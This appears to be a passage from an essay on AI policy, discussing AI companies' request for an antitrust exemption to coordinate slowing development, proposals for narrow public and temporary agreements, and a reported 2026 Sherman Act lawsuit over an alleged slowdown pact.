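AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together. The Trump administration called this "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

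In Qi's model, more competitors lead to an earlier first release and a worse first product. This is an unusual argument for leniency, but a weak reason to welcome a more concentrated industry. The model assumes that the first mover keeps the same share of the market however many rivals follow, which seems unlikely.

Felstead proposes a much narrower change than a general exemption. An existing law on joint research gives companies some protection but excludes agreements that restrict output. Congress could allow such restrictions when they respond to a specific danger, such as a newly discovered dangerous ability, and are public, temporary and open to review. Such an agreement would be poorly suited to running a cartel because the companies would have to justify it and could not extend it whenever they liked. Companies could also ask the Department of Justice for its opinion of a plan before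 adopting it.

A law like the one Amodei proposes would avoid much of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey the same law haven't made an agreement with each other. A company can also decide on its own to slow down. But in September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. These include Amodei's statement that coordinating their pace would require an antitrust waiver, and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one.

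If a court accepted such statements as evidence of an agreement, companies would have a reason to keep quiet about their delays. A rival that doesn't know about a delay can't respond by slowing down too.
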